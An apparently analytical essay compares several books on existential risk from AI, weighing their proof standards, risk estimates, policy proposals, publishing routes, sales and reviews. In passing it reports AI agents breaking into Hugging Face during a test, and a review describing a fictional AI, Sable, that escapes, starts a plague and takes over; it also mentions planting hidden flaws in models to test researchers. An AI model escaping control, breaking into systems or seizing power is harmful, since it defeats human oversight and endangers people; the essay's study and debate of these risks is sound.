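A common international target for older nuclear reactors is less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. The world has about 400 reactors, so if all only just met this target, there would be one such accident about every 25 years. Many people think that is too often, and designers of new reactors aim for a risk ten times lower, but no regulator asks for proof that an accident can't happen.

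By these standards, Yampolskiy asks for something no technology provides. Even formally verified software would not meet his demand, since he holds that every proof leaves some doubt. If he insists on complete certainty, his rule amounts to a permanent ban, whatever evidence developers produce.

Yampolskiy can reply that other industries tolerate accidents because somebody survives to learn from them. The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for a stricter standard. Beforehand, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by experiment, so they calculated how fast the burning gas would lose energy, and found that it would cool too quickly to spread the reaction. This is about as close as any technology has come to meeting Yampolskiy's demand. The calculation was possible because physicists had well-tested theories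 of how nuclei and radiation behave, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI model will do.

Yampolskiy also wants the proof before development, whereas a drug company can make and test a compound before showing that it is safe. Requiring proof that early would be unreasonable for most inventions. The Wright brothers, for example, learned to control an aeroplane by building and flying gliders. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so checking an AI only before release may be too late. McKee also told Greenberg that companies should have to pass safety checks before training a model as well as before deploying it.

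Developers would struggle to meet even the ordinary standard for aircraft. A system that ran continuously for thirty years and just met the limit for one kind of catastrophic failure would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of that failure. A 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI would be almost 400 times higher. Critics can therefore object to AI development without relying on Yampolskiy's impossible standard, as long as they have good reason to think the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent.

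### Probabilities of doom

People in the field call the chance that AI causes a disaster on this scale "p(doom)". Yampolskiy put his above 99 per cent on the podcast The Great Simplification in 2026. He was less definite when his book came out, telling Courthouse News by email that a catastrophe was not guaranteed, "but very likely". McKee's book gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction and refers to experts' assessments, according to The Charlatan, a Canadian student newspaper. McKee's book prompted McCluskey to lower his own estimate from 15 to 12 per cent, but his estimate was for human extinction this century, apparently from any cause.

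A simple calculation shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose that advanced AI brings benefits worth 100 if all goes well and a loss of 10,000 if there is a disaster. Never building it is worth 0. Suppose also that precautions cost 10 and halve the chance of disaster, *p*. The expected values are

build now: 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

build with precautions: 100 − 10,100(*p*/2) − 10 = 90 − 5,050*p*

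never build: 0.

| Chance of disaster if people build now | Build now | Build with precautions | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 85.0 | 0 | Build now |
| 1% | −1 | 39.5 | 0 | Build with precautions |
| 10% | −910 | −415 | 0 | Never build |
| 99% | −9,899 | −4,910 | 0 | Never build |

With these values, building now is best if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2 per cent, and never building is best if it is above about 1.8 per cent. McKee's estimate of 10 per cent and Yampolskiy's of 99 per cent both favour never building, so the difference between them doesn't affect the choice. The important disagreement is between them and people who think the risk is far below 1 per cent.

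McKee wants people to keep building AI, but with precautions. At a 10 per cent risk, the table rates that choice worse than never building. It would be better only if the precautions removed more than 91 per cent of the risk, which is much more than the table assumes. If they removed 99 per cent, building with precautions would be worth 79.9. McKee's policy therefore depends on the optimistic premise that safety research and regulation can make AI very much safer. Yampolskiy rejects that premise for superintelligence, which is why he prefers a ban. McKee could reply that never building isn't a real option, since somebody will build advanced AI anyway.

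Yampolskiy sometimes writes as if there were no need to weigh the risks of advanced AI against its benefits. Courthouse News quotes his book as calling the situation "high-risk, negative-reward". He probably means that the danger outweighs the possible benefit, since he writes a few lines later that the result could be prosperity. Read literally, the phrase would mean that nobody should build advanced AI at any level of risk, because the reward would be negative even without a disaster.

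Critics have good reasons to distrust such numbers. There are no past superintelligences from which to work out a failure rate. A person who says "10 per cent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but not absurd", and may not have distinguished it from 2 per cent. Using 2 per cent instead would change the best choice if precautions were a little more effective. The value of −10,000 is also a guess, and a large enough loss can justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the disaster. If the value were −1,000,000, to allow for all the people who would never be born, a risk of one in 10,000 would be enough to rule out building now.

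*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects this approach. It doesn't try to estimate the probabilities, and it makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. For example, allowing only a few licensed companies to develop advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction, but it would give those companies great power over everyone else. The calculation above leaves out this harm because it assumes that never building advanced AI hurts no one.

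But refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the choice. With the values in the table, a government that lets companies build without precautions is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 per cent. McKee makes the same point when he says that nobody can be neutral. The numbers are much more useful for working out what a person would have to believe to support a policy than for measuring the danger.

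### What the books ask for

The authors' recommendations differ mainly because they disagree about whether people can make AI safe in time.

| Proposal | Author | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Moratoria and bans | Yampolskiy | Governments can find and stop the developers who matter |
| Public money for safety research | McKee | Researchers can solve the problem, and funders can recognise good work |
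| Legal liability | McKee | The harm leaves people who can sue and a company that can pay |
| Audits and checks before training | McKee | Tests can reveal a danger before the model causes harm |
| Labels on AI-made content | McKee | The people making the content obey the law |
| Global regulation | DiCarlo | States agree on rules and allow inspections |

Yampolskiy's premise that nobody has shown AI to be controllable leads to a ban only if developers bear the burden of proof. His proposals in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* are milder than that. He suggests classifying every AI as controllable or uncontrollable and considering "limited moratoriums" and partial bans on some kinds. He also wants systems to have an undo function, limits on what they can do, and explanations in plain language. Classifying advanced AI this way would require the kind of evidence that he says people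 can't get. Regulators could treat a system as uncontrollable until its developer showed otherwise, but they would then have to accept evidence short of proof.

He makes that concession himself, writing that AI may never be 100 per cent safe but that people can make it safer "in proportion to our efforts", and he calls for more funding for safety research. That is close to McKee's position. It also fits his belief that superintelligence is almost certain to arrive, because someone who expects a ban to fail has a strong reason to want research as well. But if effort does make AI safer, demanding proof doesn't settle how much safety is enough.

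McKee's most ambitious proposal is a "moonshot" to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade. McCluskey thinks the accompanying policies are too timid for that name. He compares them to the work of the Department of Homeland Security or today's NASA, and says they would make people think roughly 10 per cent more carefully, then mostly carry on as they do now. He considers labelling the weakest policy, since a misaligned superintelligence or a professional disinformation agency would ignore the law. Labels would help people spot amateur deepfakes, but that has little to do with McKee's main argument.

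McCluskey considers liability one of the safer ideas, but warns that if it slowed American companies a lot, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker courts. Slowing unsafe AI also doesn't create safe AI. His most serious objection is to public funding for alignment research, the proposal that best fits the moonshot. The Apollo programme employed rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise, but many people consider themselves experts on alignment and they don't agree on which methods are promising. McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey suspects that researchers have already found a few strategies that would work, but that their arguments are too weak to convince most of their colleagues.

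Apollo's engineers also had an obvious test, because they could see whether a rocket reached orbit before putting anyone on board. Funders of alignment research could create smaller tests, for instance by training a model with a hidden flaw and seeing which teams found it. This would identify people who are good at finding flaws planted by other people. It would be weaker evidence that they could find a flaw that a superintelligence was trying to conceal, but it would be better than choosing experts by reputation. McCluskey admits that he would like to condemn McKee's chapter on solutions but can't, because it describes the leading safety plans more accurately than he would wish.

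McKee later explained in forum comments that he argued for safe innovation rather than for stopping because he thought it was the better strategy. He added that if the safety requirements were strong enough, they might slow or restrict development anyway. A company that had to meet the standard for aircraft before training a superintelligence might have to wait as long as it would under a moratorium, but it would know what evidence could end the wait.

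DiCarlo's proposals for a United Nations charter and an international agency rest on a different premise, that a disaster caused by AI in one country could harm every other country, so national laws aren't enough. McKee agrees that international cooperation is essential, and told Writers N Authors that it would be unjust for a few Western governments or companies to set the rules for everyone. He wants governments to track who has enough specialised chips to build the most powerful systems. DiCarlo's agency and Yampolskiy's bans would both need these records, so all three authors could support this first step even though they disagree about later ones.

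Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a similar compromise in *Radical Optionality*, in which governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act later. They think some measures can reduce the risk without slowing innovation much. This approach suits people who are unsure how likely a disaster is, because they can wait for more evidence. Waiting is harder to reconcile with Yampolskiy's fear that the decisive evidence will be a disaster that nobody survives.

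McKee suggested one way to collect evidence before that point. He told Greenberg that companies should have to write down, before training a model, what they expect it to be able to do. Companies whose forecasts were mostly right would earn some trust, and those whose forecasts were badly wrong would get less freedom to train the next model. This would put the burden of proof on developers without asking for the impossible. Regulators would have to stop companies from protecting themselves with vague forecasts, perhaps by requiring a probability for each ability and scoring the results. Greenberg worried that a model might suddenly gain abilities that no earlier model had, so that tests which had worked for years would stop working. A company with an excellent forecasting record could then be wrong the first time a forecast really mattered.

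## Who published the books and how many people they reached

The five books were published in different ways, which affects how much checking a manuscript gets, what the book costs and how easily an ordinary reader will come across it. CRC Press, an academic publisher, published Yampolskiy's. St. Martin's, a large New York trade house, published Barrat's, and Prometheus, a much smaller trade imprint, published DiCarlo's. McKee released his own book through Amazon. Axiom gave away a PDF, and a little-known British press then sold the paperback.

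### Who checks a manuscript

An academic press usually sends a proposal, and sometimes the whole manuscript, to a few specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. They seldom check every proof and reference. CRC Press published Yampolskiy's book in a series on AI and robotics, but the copy-editing seems to have been light. One reader on the book-review site Goodreads complained of several typos, a chapter that seemed to come from another book, and the use of "we" by a single author. Yampolskiy put the book together largely from his earlier papers, which may explain these problems.

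A trade publisher normally buys a book from an agent based on a proposal. An editor works on structure and style, a copy-editor corrects the language, and a lawyer may check for libel. The author is usually responsible for checking the facts, and no outside specialist has to approve the argument. Small imprints follow much the same steps with fewer people. Prometheus, DiCarlo's publisher, belongs to Globe Pequot. Reviewers could request advance copies of DiCarlo's and Barrat's books through NetGalley, a website where publishers offer them.

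Nobody has to edit a self-published book. Amazon checks that the file works and that the content doesn't break its rules, but it doesn't look for mistakes. Authors can hire editors or ask experts to read a draft, but buyers can rarely tell how much checking was done. McKee's Amazon page includes praise from Tegmark and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, so well-informed people had at least looked at the book, though people who endorse a book don't have to correct it.

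Axiom had less confirmed outside help than any of the other authors. When he posted the PDF as funnyfranco, he wrote that he was trying traditional publishers but thought his chances were low. The Australian bookseller Readings lists the paperback's publisher as Inveniam Viam Publishing ("inveniam viam" is Latin for "I will find a way"). If Axiom owns the press, he self-published both the PDF and the paperback. Trade publishers usually take a year or more to turn a finished manuscript into a book. The paperback came out seven weeks after the PDF, which would have left little time for outside editing unless it had begun earlier.

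A publisher's name is therefore weak evidence about whether a book's argument is right. It is better evidence about price and distribution.

### Formats and prices

Simon & Schuster's *Books by Christopher DiCarlo* page lists *Building a God* only as a hardcover, while Barrat's publisher offers his book in almost every format. The prices below are list prices where sellers give them, in US dollars unless marked.

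| Author | Publisher | Formats and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | CRC Press | Hardback; paperback $39.95; e-book A$67.99; audiobook $20.99 |
| McKee | Himself, through Amazon | Print $11.99; e-book $9.99; audiobook C$23.25 |
| DiCarlo | Prometheus | Hardcover $29.95 |
| Barrat | St. Martin's | Hardcover $30; e-book $15.99; audiobook; paperback $20 from December 2026 |
| Axiom | Himself, then Inveniam Viam | PDF free; paperback $20.50 |

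Yampolskiy's paperback costs more than three times as much as McKee's. Academic publishers set prices with university libraries in mind, and even the e-book is expensive at the Australian bookseller Angus & Robertson. No cheaper version came out until 28 April 2026, when Tantor Media released a ten-and-a-half-hour audiobook, read by Paul Boehmer. It lists for about half the price of the paperback and may reach listeners who would never buy from an academic press.

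McKee set low prices from the start. According to Audible, he narrated the audiobook himself and holds its copyright. Barrat also read his own book. Audible's Canadian page and NetGalley both give its release date as 2 September 2025, not 16 September, the release date of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers Weekly lists the hardcover price, Kobo sells the e-book, and Books-A-Million is taking orders for the paperback. Macmillan Audio's recording also comes on a Playaway, a small audio player that holds one book and that libraries lend out.

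Axiom charges for the printed book, which the online shop BooksCloud sells for $20.50, but he promised that some version would always be free. He called publishing "a means to an end" and asked only that people who engaged with his argument read the first chapter.

### Sales and best-seller claims

Neither the authors nor the publishers appear to have released sales figures for any of the five books. BookScan, the trade's main count of US print sales, is open only to subscribers and leaves out e-books and audiobooks.

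The closest thing to a sales claim is the line "#1 BEST SELLER AMAZON.ca" at the top of McKee's Amazon and Audible listings, which give no category or date. Amazon ranks books in many categories and updates the rankings often, so a book can reach first place in a small category and hold it for only a few hours.

McKee's e-book ranked 823,678th in the American Kindle Store on 11 May 2024 but 62nd in Safety & Health Engineering, according to a saved copy of its page. It also ranked 344th in Web Site Design, which is not its subject. If a book behind more than 800,000 others can be 62nd in a category, it probably doesn't take many sales to be first. These rankings cover one format in one country, almost six months after publication, so they can't show how the book sold in Canada when it came out. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't show how many copies McKee sold that day.

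*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a stronger claim to a wide readership. On 5 October 2025 it appeared on two of the *New York Times* nonfiction best-seller lists, one that counts only hardcovers and one that adds e-books to printed copies. Both cover all new nonfiction rather than a narrow category of engineering. The newspaper compiles these lists from a week's sales at many booksellers, and a book usually needs several thousand sales that week to appear. The lists don't give the number of copies sold either, and advance orders help authors who already have a following.

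Barrat's book and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had similar starts. St. Martin's published Barrat, and Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares. Both are large trade houses, and they released the books two weeks apart. The books covered the same danger, and Barrat had already written a well-known book about it. A big publisher therefore can't fully explain why Yudkowsky and Soares's book was more successful. They also had a large online following and a title that people could repeat and argue with, but how much each of these contributed is unknown.

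### What Goodreads ratings measure

Goodreads publishes counts for four of the five books and for the best-seller. Its users can rate a book from one to five stars, review it, or mark it as one they want to read. The counts come from different dates, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Book by | Date of count | Ratings | Average stars | Written reviews | Want to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
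| McKee | 29 July 2025 | 60 | 4.2 | 24 | not given |
| Yampolskiy | 21 March 2026 | 47 | 4.1 | 7 | 590 |
| DiCarlo | 20 May 2026 | 29 | 3.9 | 5 | not given |
| Barrat | 12 March 2026 | 148 | 3.5 | 43 | 4,869 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 26 December 2025 | 3,169 | 4.0 | 577 | 9,956 |

In December 2025, after only 101 days on sale, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had about eleven times as many ratings as the other four books combined. The count for Barrat's recent book had barely risen by 18 May 2026, when Goodreads showed 156 ratings. Goodreads lists 3,911 ratings for his 2013 book, *Our Final Invention*, more than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had in December, though they took about twelve years to accumulate.

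Most readers never rate a book, so rating counts can't be converted into sales. Yampolskiy's 47 ratings would mean about 2,350 readers if one reader in 50 left a rating, or 9,400 if one in 200 did. Nobody knows the right fraction, and it probably differs between people who buy academic paperbacks and people who follow new trade releases. But the gap between the best-seller and the rest is much too large for such a difference to explain.

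Some ratings also come from people who got the book free. Of the first eight reviews on Barrat's page, five thank NetGalley or the publisher for an advance copy, and one of those five reviewers had given up after a tenth of the book. Among McKee's early reviewers, one on Audible calls him a mentor, and one on Amazon, who works in AI safety, disclosed that McKee had provided the audiobook. Three of the first fourteen reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's best-seller are by people who had reviewed nothing else on the site. All three reviews appeared within two days of publication, and the reviewers may have joined just to praise the book.

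Adding up ratings also counts some people twice. At least one person gave five stars to both Barrat's book and the best-seller, after reading several other books on the subject.

Barrat's book has nearly half as many "want to read" marks as the best-seller, but less than a twentieth as many ratings. One possible reason is that Goodreads runs prize draws for publishers and automatically marks a book as "want to read" for everyone who enters, though it is unclear whether St. Martin's held such a draw. Even without a draw, marking a book takes one click, and many people who do it never open the book.

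Users have put McKee's book on lists of books and audiobooks for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. These lists are a better clue to who read it. Many effective altruists already worry about AI, so although McKee wrote for newcomers, at least some of his readers must have needed little introduction to the subject.

### Libraries and a forum score

A library record shows that a library holds a book, not that anybody has read it. The Technical University of Munich has Yampolskiy's book as an e-book, but university libraries often license e-books in large packages, so perhaps nobody there chose it. A Canadian law library has a printed copy, which somebody probably chose. East Carolina University has Barrat's book, and so does the public library in Kingston, Ontario, where two people had reserved its copy, which is better evidence of interest than a catalogue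 entry. A reader in Indiana wrote on Yampolskiy's Goodreads page in January 2026 that no public library in the state seemed to have his book.

These are single records, not a survey of holdings. But they fit what one would expect, since academic presses sell mainly to universities and other specialist libraries, while public libraries buy more from trade publishers.

The only public sign of how many people noticed the free PDF of *Driven to Extinction* is the score of +3 on funnyfranco's forum post. Scores on such forums are votes in favour minus votes against. Established members' votes can count for more than one point, and a post normally starts with its author's own vote. The +3 could have come from one or two approving readers, or from a larger number whose votes mostly cancelled out. The score doesn't count downloads, so hundreds of people could have read the book without voting, but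 a large audience is unlikely because posts with low scores soon become hard to find.

### Free copies and talks

Some people also got McKee's book for free. A supporter who thought as many people as possible should read it offered to order copies from Amazon for anyone who sent an address, then arranged for a service called Impact Books to give them away from January 2024. The supporter wanted a worldwide halt to AGI development and was a little disappointed that McKee hadn't called for one, but still considered the book the best introduction available. Recipients were encouraged to pass their copies on.

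Free copies make the number of readers even harder to work out. A copy that a donor buys on Amazon counts as a sale even if the recipient never reads it, and a copy shared around an office counts only once even if several people read it. The number of free copies does not appear to be public.

McKee also spoke at Carleton University in Ottawa, where a student reporter from The Charlatan heard his remark about baking cookies and later reviewed the book. His podcast, *The Reality Check*, has been downloaded more than four million times, according to Amazon. That total covers all its episodes, most of them presumably not about AI, and someone who downloaded 200 episodes is counted 200 times.

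Some of Barrat's audience has read only a summary of his book. Blinkist's summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* presents five ideas in 18 minutes, while the audiobook runs almost eight and a half hours. The summary has 75 ratings, about half as many as the book has on Goodreads. Its readers learn what Barrat concludes but can hardly judge the interviews he bases his conclusions on.

### How a press release became research news

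Yampolskiy's publisher probably reached more people with a free announcement than with the book. The announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, went out before publication and described the book as an "extensive review" of the scientific literature. Newsweek and Courthouse News used the publisher's material. Neuroscience News reprinted the announcement almost word for word. The reprint kept a sentence with a missing verb ("Simply predicting the issues not be possible"), so nobody seems to have edited it.

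Neuroscience News credited Taylor & Francis, the owner of CRC Press, and told readers where to order the book. But it presented the text as "AI research news" and named the book as the "original research". A reader could easily conclude that scientists had just made a discovery, when a publisher was promoting a book that repeated arguments its author had been making for years. Several outlets carrying the same announcement count as one source, and their coverage is evidence of the publisher's effective publicity.

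### Yampolskiy's podcast audience

Yampolskiy has also given long interviews on popular podcasts, including those of Lex Fridman and Joe Rogan. View counts for these interviews are an imprecise measure of their audience because they count plays rather than people, usually leave out those who listened in another app, and don't show how many stopped after ten minutes. They also don't measure how many people read the book. If a million people heard an interview and one in 2,000 bought the book, that would be 500 sales, a good result for an academic paperback, but 99.95 per cent of the audience would know his views only from the interview.

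Some podcast listeners go on to read the book. Two of the seven people who reviewed Yampolskiy's book on Goodreads mention a podcast. One, a self-described sceptic, had been impressed by him on Fridman's show and found the same qualities in the book. The other discovered him through Rogan and decided to read the book because Yampolskiy seemed so sure that we are living in a simulation.

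## How reviewers judged the books' rigor

A reviewer can judge a book's rigor by asking whether the author defines the main terms and uses them consistently, whether the conclusions follow from the premises, whether the sources are sound and used fairly, and whether the author answers the best objections. Few people who have written publicly about these five books asked all of these questions.

Much of the public response to these books consists of endorsements, star ratings and news reports rather than reviews. A reviewer reads the book and is free to dislike it. Endorsers supply praise for the cover, and publishers don't print endorsements that criticise the book. Goodreads users can leave a star rating without giving a reason, and reporters can write from a press release without reading the book.

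### Reviews of DiCarlo, Barrat and McKee

Publishers Weekly's unsigned review of DiCarlo's *Building a God* is the harshest. The reviewer called the book "scattered" and complained that it hardly mentions AI during a long explanation of basic ethics and critical thinking, including Thomas Hobbes, cultural relativism and the rule that an argument needs at least one premise. The reviewer also said that long quotations on nearly every page made the book feel like a collection of other people's thoughts. A bookseller's listing dates the review to 4 November 2024, eleven weeks before the book came out.

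These complaints are mainly about how DiCarlo organised his material. A reader who has never studied philosophy may need to learn what a premise is, and long quotations don't make a claim false, though they can hide the lack of an argument. More seriously, the reviewer found that DiCarlo's reasoning doesn't explain how a machine would become conscious and disobey.

The reviewer also thought DiCarlo exaggerated in claiming that controlling AI matters more than dealing with climate change, nuclear annihilation or world hunger. But if AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, as McKee estimates, that ranking would be reasonable. The reviewer needed to explain why the risk is smaller but did not.

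Kirkus Reviews was much kinder to Barrat. On 15 May 2025, four months before publication, its reviewer called *The Intelligence Explosion* "gripping" and noted that Barrat acknowledges AI's benefits for medicine, robotics and science. But the reviewer summarised the argument without testing it, and recommended the book to readers whether they "agree or disagree". The reviewer also praised the book's plentiful notes, while Publishers Weekly's reviewer found few alternative perspectives in it. Both can be right, because an author can supply hundreds of notes and still cite almost only people who agree with him.

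Both magazines review books before publication, largely to help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Their reviews run 200 or 300 words, which is enough to point out a missing step in an argument but not to work out whether the author could supply it.

McCluskey reviewed *Uncontrollable* at greater length on his blog, Bayesian Investor, on 23 January 2025. He called it by far the best introduction to AI risk for people who know little about AI. He said that most books on AI contain something discredited by the time they are fourteen months old, but he found no clear example in McKee's. He warned that some people had come to distrust 80,000 Hours, an organisation McKee recommends for careers advice. He thought the book's faults, mainly overconfidence, made it perhaps 10 per cent less valuable than an ideal book would be.

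The charge of overconfidence is surprising because McKee is the most cautious of the five authors. He hedges his main conclusion but is less careful about some of the steps, such as when he dismisses Asimov's laws outright. McCluskey's review is the most useful one of any of the five books because he also checked McKee's definitions and reasoning, and found weak points in both. But he took the risk of extinction seriously before he read the book, so he was unlikely to challenge its basic premise. A reviewer who thought superintelligence was centuries away might have raised more objections.

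The student who reviewed the same book for The Charlatan praised McKee's clear writing and command of the information, but found the "key messages" at the end of each chapter repetitive. The student wasn't sure whether "final invention" meant humanity's greatest invention or the cause of its end, and repeated McKee's estimate of the risk of extinction without asking where it came from. The student seems to have been new to the subject, judging by a remark that an artificial neural network "imitates the body". McKee wrote for such readers, so their opinion of his clarity is useful, but they can't easily tell whether he is right.

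### A review that tests the argument

Of the five books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received the most searching review. Kraus (2025) reviewed it on 5 December for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

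Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against hackers. Kraus replies that such comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people with a craving for ice cream. Kraus points out that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the model and make changes.

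Kraus also finds it implausible how people behave in the book's story about Sable, an AI that escapes and takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague that follows. The break-in at Hugging Face supports him only partly. OpenAI did identify its own agents as responsible, but only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm, so developers may be slower to notice trouble than Kraus assumes.

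His most important objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without that break, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yampolskiy relies on a similar break when he says people will have only one chance, and so does Barrat when he predicts an intelligence explosion. Anyone reviewing their books in the same way would have asked them to defend this assumption.

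Kraus, who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and he doesn't conclude that the danger is small. He mentions McKee's book only in a list of earlier works.

### Endorsements and news items

The publisher's page for Yampolskiy's book quotes praise from the physicist Tegmark, the journalist Barrat and the philosopher Arvan. Tegmark asks whether humanity should risk "collective suicide" by building a species it can't understand or control, which takes the book's conclusion for granted. Barrat writes that "absolute control is out of reach", a weaker claim than the book's title. Arvan says the research Yampolskiy has collected shows that AI is inherently unpredictable. None of them mentions a weakness in the book or says they checked a proof, so their endorsements show little more than that they were willing to recommend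 it.

Courthouse News devoted an article to the book without assessing it. The reporter relied on the publisher's announcement and Yampolskiy's emails, and quoted no other researcher.

In the article, Yampolskiy marvels at living just before the arrival of AGI. He writes that, given the lifespan of the universe, the chance of existing at this moment is "infinitely small". But people can only exist during human history, and by one common estimate, about 8 billion of the 117 billion people born so far, or 7 per cent, are alive now. His main argument doesn't depend on this passage, but a critical reviewer might have questioned it.

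### Peer review of Yampolskiy's papers

Web searches found no scholarly review of Yampolskiy's book, though they may have missed one in a specialist journal. DiCarlo's book has had at least one, Tolbert's *Book Review* (2025) in *The Journal of Values-Based Leadership*. Journals review only a small share of new books, often long after publication, so the apparent lack of a review doesn't count for or against Yampolskiy's arguments.

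The nearest substitute is the peer review of the papers on which Yampolskiy based his chapters, in which specialists advised the journals' editors on whether to publish each paper and what he should correct. The *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility* received his paper on controllability on 9 March 2022 and accepted it on 31 March. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* published his papers on prediction and explanation, and *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published the one on verification. So journals had accepted the core of the book, though not every chapter, before it came out.

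Twenty-two days is a short time to review a paper as long as Yampolskiy's, which draws on thirteen fields, and few referees could have checked all of it. The references listed on the journal's page include Turing's 1936 proof, an economist's working paper, a column by the president of an engineering society and a forum post by Yudkowsky. These sources deserve very different amounts of trust, and a referee's approval of the whole paper doesn't make the weaker ones more reliable.

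The conclusion in the abstract, that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", is also cautiously worded. A referee could accept it and still reject Yampolskiy's much stronger claim that no safe design for a superintelligence exists.

### A study of 81 papers

Peer review may guarantee even less rigor on this subject than on others. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind academic writing on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?*, a study published in *AI and Ethics*. In September 2024 they searched only Scopus and Web of Science, two selective databases, because they expected journals listed there to enforce high standards of argument. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, and dropped another 29 after reading the papers in full. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

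Bareis and colleagues used a much more careful procedure than the "extensive review" in Yampolskiy's press release, since he admits to cherry-picking quotations. They found many bold claims with little support. Authors often left AGI poorly defined, assumed that machines would become conscious, or calculated probabilities that gave their guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity". Almost none of them discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any future AI would depend on.

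The study leaves out books, so it doesn't assess any of the five, but it discusses a conference paper in which Yampolskiy argues, as he does elsewhere, that the first AGI is very unlikely to be safe. Bareis and colleagues present this as one of many questionable probability estimates. They also note that Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves observed in a 2015 survey that blogs, books and other writing without peer review dominate the debate.

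Reviewers could still put the same questions to the books. DiCarlo does badly on consciousness, for the reason Publishers Weekly's reviewer gave. Bareis and colleagues distrust figures like Yampolskiy's 99 per cent and McKee's 10 per cent, though McKee says openly that everyone is guessing. Barrat would have to answer the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the 81 papers. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would need a long period of accelerating growth, but that chips are getting harder to improve and research yields smaller gains for the same effort. Barrat could reply that AI systems might make research more productive, but he would need evidence that they would do so fast enough.

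The study by Bareis and colleagues also has weaknesses. They write that "many" papers have a certain fault, or that "almost no" papers avoid it, without giving the numbers. They concentrate on assumptions and rhetoric, but an author who uses alarming metaphors may still have a valid argument. For example, they cite Alfonseca and colleagues only for referring to Turing's test of machine intelligence, and don't discuss that paper's proof about containment. They also conclude that fears of uncontrollable AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible predictions. They published this six months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the break-in is worrying whether or not the agents were conscious.

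The paper also misidentifies AlphaGo, the program behind the breakthrough in the game of Go, as Aleph Alpha, which is a German AI company. The journal took fourteen weeks to accept the paper, and none of its referees seems to have noticed the error.

Axiom does best on the test that nearly all the 81 papers fail, because his argument is about the economic and political conditions in which people build AI. But there seem to be no independent reviews of his book, *Driven to Extinction*, and searching turns up only shop listings. Editors rarely commission reviews of books by unknown authors from unknown presses, so the lack of reviews is little evidence of the book's quality.

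The shop description of funnyfranco's paperback claims that "no one really delves into the systemic issue with the necessary depth". A reviewer who knew the field could have mentioned *Feeding the Beast*, a 2021 conference paper by Leggett that Bareis and colleagues single out for praise. Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism, which he describes as a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital. His paper came out four years before Axiom's book.
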